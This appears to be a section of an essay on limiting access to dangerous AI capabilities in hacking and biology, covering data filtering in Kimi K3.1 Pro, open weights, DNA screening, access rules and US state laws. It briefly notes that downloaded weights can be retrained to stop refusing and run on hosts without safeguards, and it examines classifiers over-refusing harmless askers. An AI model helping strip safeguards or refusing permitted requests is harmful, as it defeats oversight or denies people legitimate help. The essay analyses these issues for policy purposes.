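A developer can also try to make a model worse at something dangerous before anyone uses it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed cybersecurity material from the model's training texts and from its exercises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Reuters reports that the company wanted to keep the model's general programming skills.

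Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filter. The previous model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filter therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

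Moonshot said it aimed not to release a model that exceeded the best existing hacking ability, which is a modest goal. NIST, the US standards agency, had found that the previous Kimi was better at cyberattacks than the strongest downloadable model of June 2026. K3.1 Pro is much stronger still, so releasing it very probably raises the level of hacking ability that anyone can download, even with the filter.

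Ordinary programming ability seems to have suffered little. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, though the figure comes from Moonshot's launch post. Defenders lose the most. A small company looking for holes in its own software gets a weaker tool and can't apply for an exemption, because the model lacks the knowledge no matter who is using it.

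There is some evidence that filtering can work better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dual-use biology from the training data of fairly small models. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text did not undo the effect, and filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. But the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a much larger model, which may be able to infer the missing information.

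### Why downloadable models change the problem

Moonshot filtered the training data because it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. According to Maier, the company promised to release them by 4 November. People who download the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without an account, a classifier or a company watching for patterns. They can also train it further to stop it refusing requests. Forkast notes that people can copy such a model and run it offline, beyond any central control.

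The weights of the previous Kimi take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Running a model of that size takes far more expensive equipment, so many people will use it through a hosting company, which could add its own safeguards. But anyone who wants to avoid them can look for a host that has none, and Moonshot can't recall copies of the weights.

Restrictions on a closed model work only until a downloadable model can do the same things. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models now trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025. The institute called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may shorten the lag further. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training a model on Fable's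 best outputs.

A head start of a few months can be very useful in computer security. Anthropic began giving organisations that maintain critical software access to Mythos in about April 2026, and later added roughly 150 more in over fifteen countries. If downloadable models lagged by four to seven months, the first organisations had until between August and November to find and fix weaknesses before such a model could find them too. A software company can often publish a fix within days, but its customers may take much longer to install it.

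The same head start is less useful in biology. Developers can find out what a new model makes possible and warn the companies that sell genetic material, and health agencies can revise their plans. But seven months is too short to build a vaccine factory, pass a law in several countries or improve the air in most public buildings, so the delay is most useful to defenders who have already decided how to use it.

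### Materials and laboratories

Restrictions on materials work whichever model gave the advice. Many companies make DNA to order, and careful ones check who the customer is and compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order and may ask what it is for. Most customers never notice the check, so it excludes far fewer harmless people than a block on biology questions does. It can still exclude amateurs, because a supplier may refuse to sell to anyone who isn't affiliated with an institution.

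Screening offers little protection if customers can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and the MIT test that Dario Amodei cited suggests that such suppliers are easy to find. Legal requirements to screen have been patchy. In the United States, a framework issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace it. Such a funding condition doesn't bind customers who pay with their own money. The European Commission proposed screening requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, and US senators introduced a bill in early 2026 to make screening compulsory. Until such laws take effect, a supplier that doesn't screen risks losing customers and damaging its reputation, but often faces no penalty.

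Contract laboratories and those that run experiments on remote instructions could check customers the same way. They have an advantage over a chatbot's classifier because they see what a customer wants to make. None of these checks helps against a cyberattack, which needs no materials beyond a computer.

### What people may publish or give to patients

Restricting publication is a late and unreliable way to control access to dangerous findings. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two groups of scientists and their journals to leave out details of experiments on how bird flu spreads. The board reversed its position a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012 without the cuts. By then the researchers, reviewers and editors had seen the results. Journal rules also apply mostly to people who already work under supervision.

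Rules on treatment are much more effective because they apply to the companies and doctors who supply it. They stop people from selling untested drugs to desperate people. They also exclude some patients from treatment that nobody will ever test in an ordinary trial, for example because only a dozen people in the world have the same mutation.

Pall Thordarson, whose institute made the vaccine for Conyngham's dog Rosie, has called for countries to rethink how they regulate and fund personalised medicine. A trial gives many patients the same product, but a personalised vaccine is different for each patient. Regulators could instead approve a laboratory's process for choosing targets, making the vaccine and testing its purity, and then track the patients as a group.

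In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation alone, after about six months of development. That November, leaders of the US drug regulator proposed a way to approve such therapies based on results from a few patients when scientists understand the cause of the disease well. Funding is just as important. At the price Sid Sijbrandij estimates, most families won't be able to afford a personalised therapy, whatever chatbots are allowed to answer.

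### The case for wide access

About 300 million people have one of several thousand rare diseases, most of which have no approved treatment. Companies often can't recover the cost of developing a drug for the few patients with any one disease. A specialist may see only one case in a career, but a parent will work on their child's case every night. In 2012 Matt Might, a computer scientist with no medical training, published a blog post about his son Bertrand, the first patient diagnosed with NGLY1 deficiency. Other parents found it through web searches, which gave researchers a group of patients to study. Parents like him could do much more with a system that reads the whole literature and proposes what to test, but a credential check would turn them away.

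Researchers outside rich institutions have the training but lack money and colleagues. When Anthropic tested how well Claude could design proteins that attach to a chosen target, it allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, a budget that *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) concedes was beyond the vast majority of protein designers. Claude has since sped up more than 30 free programs used for this work, making them about four times as fast on average. If the whole budget went on running such programs, the cost would fall to around $2,500. Anthropic released the faster code to everyone and is co-sponsoring a competition that will test more than 5,000 designs in a laboratory, a step that outsiders can rarely pay for. A university with no specialist in a field may gain more from an AI model than one with ten, so a rule that favours well-known institutions may give access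 to those who benefit least.

Access to the subsidies also depends on position. Anthropic offers scientists a cheaper plan, but only a principal investigator, the head of a research group, or the equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution can register for it. Any researcher may apply for its separate grants of up to $50,000 in credits.

Amateurs also help because they don't know what the field has given up on. Liam Price tried a problem on which specialists had all started in the same wrong direction. The case shows the value of letting many people try things that a professional would consider a waste of time, though it doesn't show that amateurs have better ideas, since the new idea came from the model.

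The most serious argument concerns power. If only a few companies have the best systems and decide who may use them for biology, they also influence which diseases people work on. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reports partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic has therefore begun to develop drugs itself while withholding Fable's full abilities from professional drug developers and deciding which of them may have Mythos. Families affected by muscular dystrophy may be very glad of Anthropic's programmes, but a rival laboratory whose application for access is rejected has reason to wonder why. The decision would be easier to trust if someone without a stake in the market made it or could overrule it.

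Supporters of restrictions can reply that a delayed discovery is usually still made eventually, while an epidemic can't be undone. But for a patient with a year to live, a two-year delay is no better than a refusal. The reply is strongest for the small set of questions whose answers could contribute to mass harm. It doesn't justify restricting the millions of other questions about biology, or any questions about mathematics.

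### Three rules and two requests

A father with no medical training might ask which existing medicines could be worth discussing with his daughter's specialist, given her rare disease and test results. That request is benign. Someone else might ask for help planning research into why some viruses spread more easily than others, which is a dual-use request.

| Rule | The father's question | The virus question |
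|---|---|---|
| Open by default | A full answer | A full answer for anyone who doesn't reveal a harmful purpose |
| Graded by credentials | A limited answer, unless a doctor asks for him | A full answer for vetted virologists, a limited one for everyone else |
| Graded by the hazard of the question | A full answer | A general explanation for everyone, including vaccine researchers |

Openness by default serves the father well. But answering the virus question is defensible only if later obstacles, such as DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work, are reliable enough to stop the people who shouldn't have the answer. The gaps in screening give reason to doubt this. For a request to attack a computer network, there may be no later obstacle.

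Grading access by credentials denies the father help with a question that would be harmless whoever asked it. On the virus question, it gives vaccine researchers the help they need, but it also gives the same help to the occasional dangerous insider. Grading by hazard helps the father and stops the insider, but it also stops the people most likely to develop the vaccine.

A combined rule would sort questions by hazard and check credentials only for the hazardous ones. Suppose a million people, 50,000 of them with credentials, each ask one biology question. Of these questions, 1,000 are hazardous, and people with credentials ask 900 of those. Requiring credentials for every biology question would turn away 950,000 people. Refusing every hazardous question would turn away 1,000 people, including 900 with credentials. The combined rule would turn away only the 100 people without credentials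 who ask hazardous questions.

That assumes the classifier sorts questions perfectly. If it also flagged 2% of the harmless questions, the combined rule would turn away about 19,000 more people, nearly all of them innocent. At that error rate, the classifier's accuracy would affect far more people than the choice between a pure hazard rule and a combined one.

Anthropic's two versions of one model roughly follow the combined rule, but the company draws the boundary widely. The father would probably get his answer from Fable. If he then asked for a new molecule, the question would go to a weaker model, and he would be very unlikely to qualify for Mythos. An identity check could give people like him a way in. It would discourage people who fear the police, though it would not show that he knew any biology. A named specialist could also vouch for his project.

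### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, let AI companies make nearly all the decisions about who can use their models and for what. Both laws require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers.

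SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon can count. Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, so the law includes the idea of uplift without using the word. The law also requires developers to publish the general restrictions on using a new model.

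Neither law requires a company to check who its users are, refuse a particular question or have an expert review an answer, and neither regulates DNA sales. A developer could comply whether it opened a model to everyone or limited it to a hundred chosen organisations, as long as it met its publishing and reporting duties and followed its own framework. The laws also give no right of appeal to a father whose question a classifier has wrongly flagged, or to a laboratory that has failed a company's vetting.
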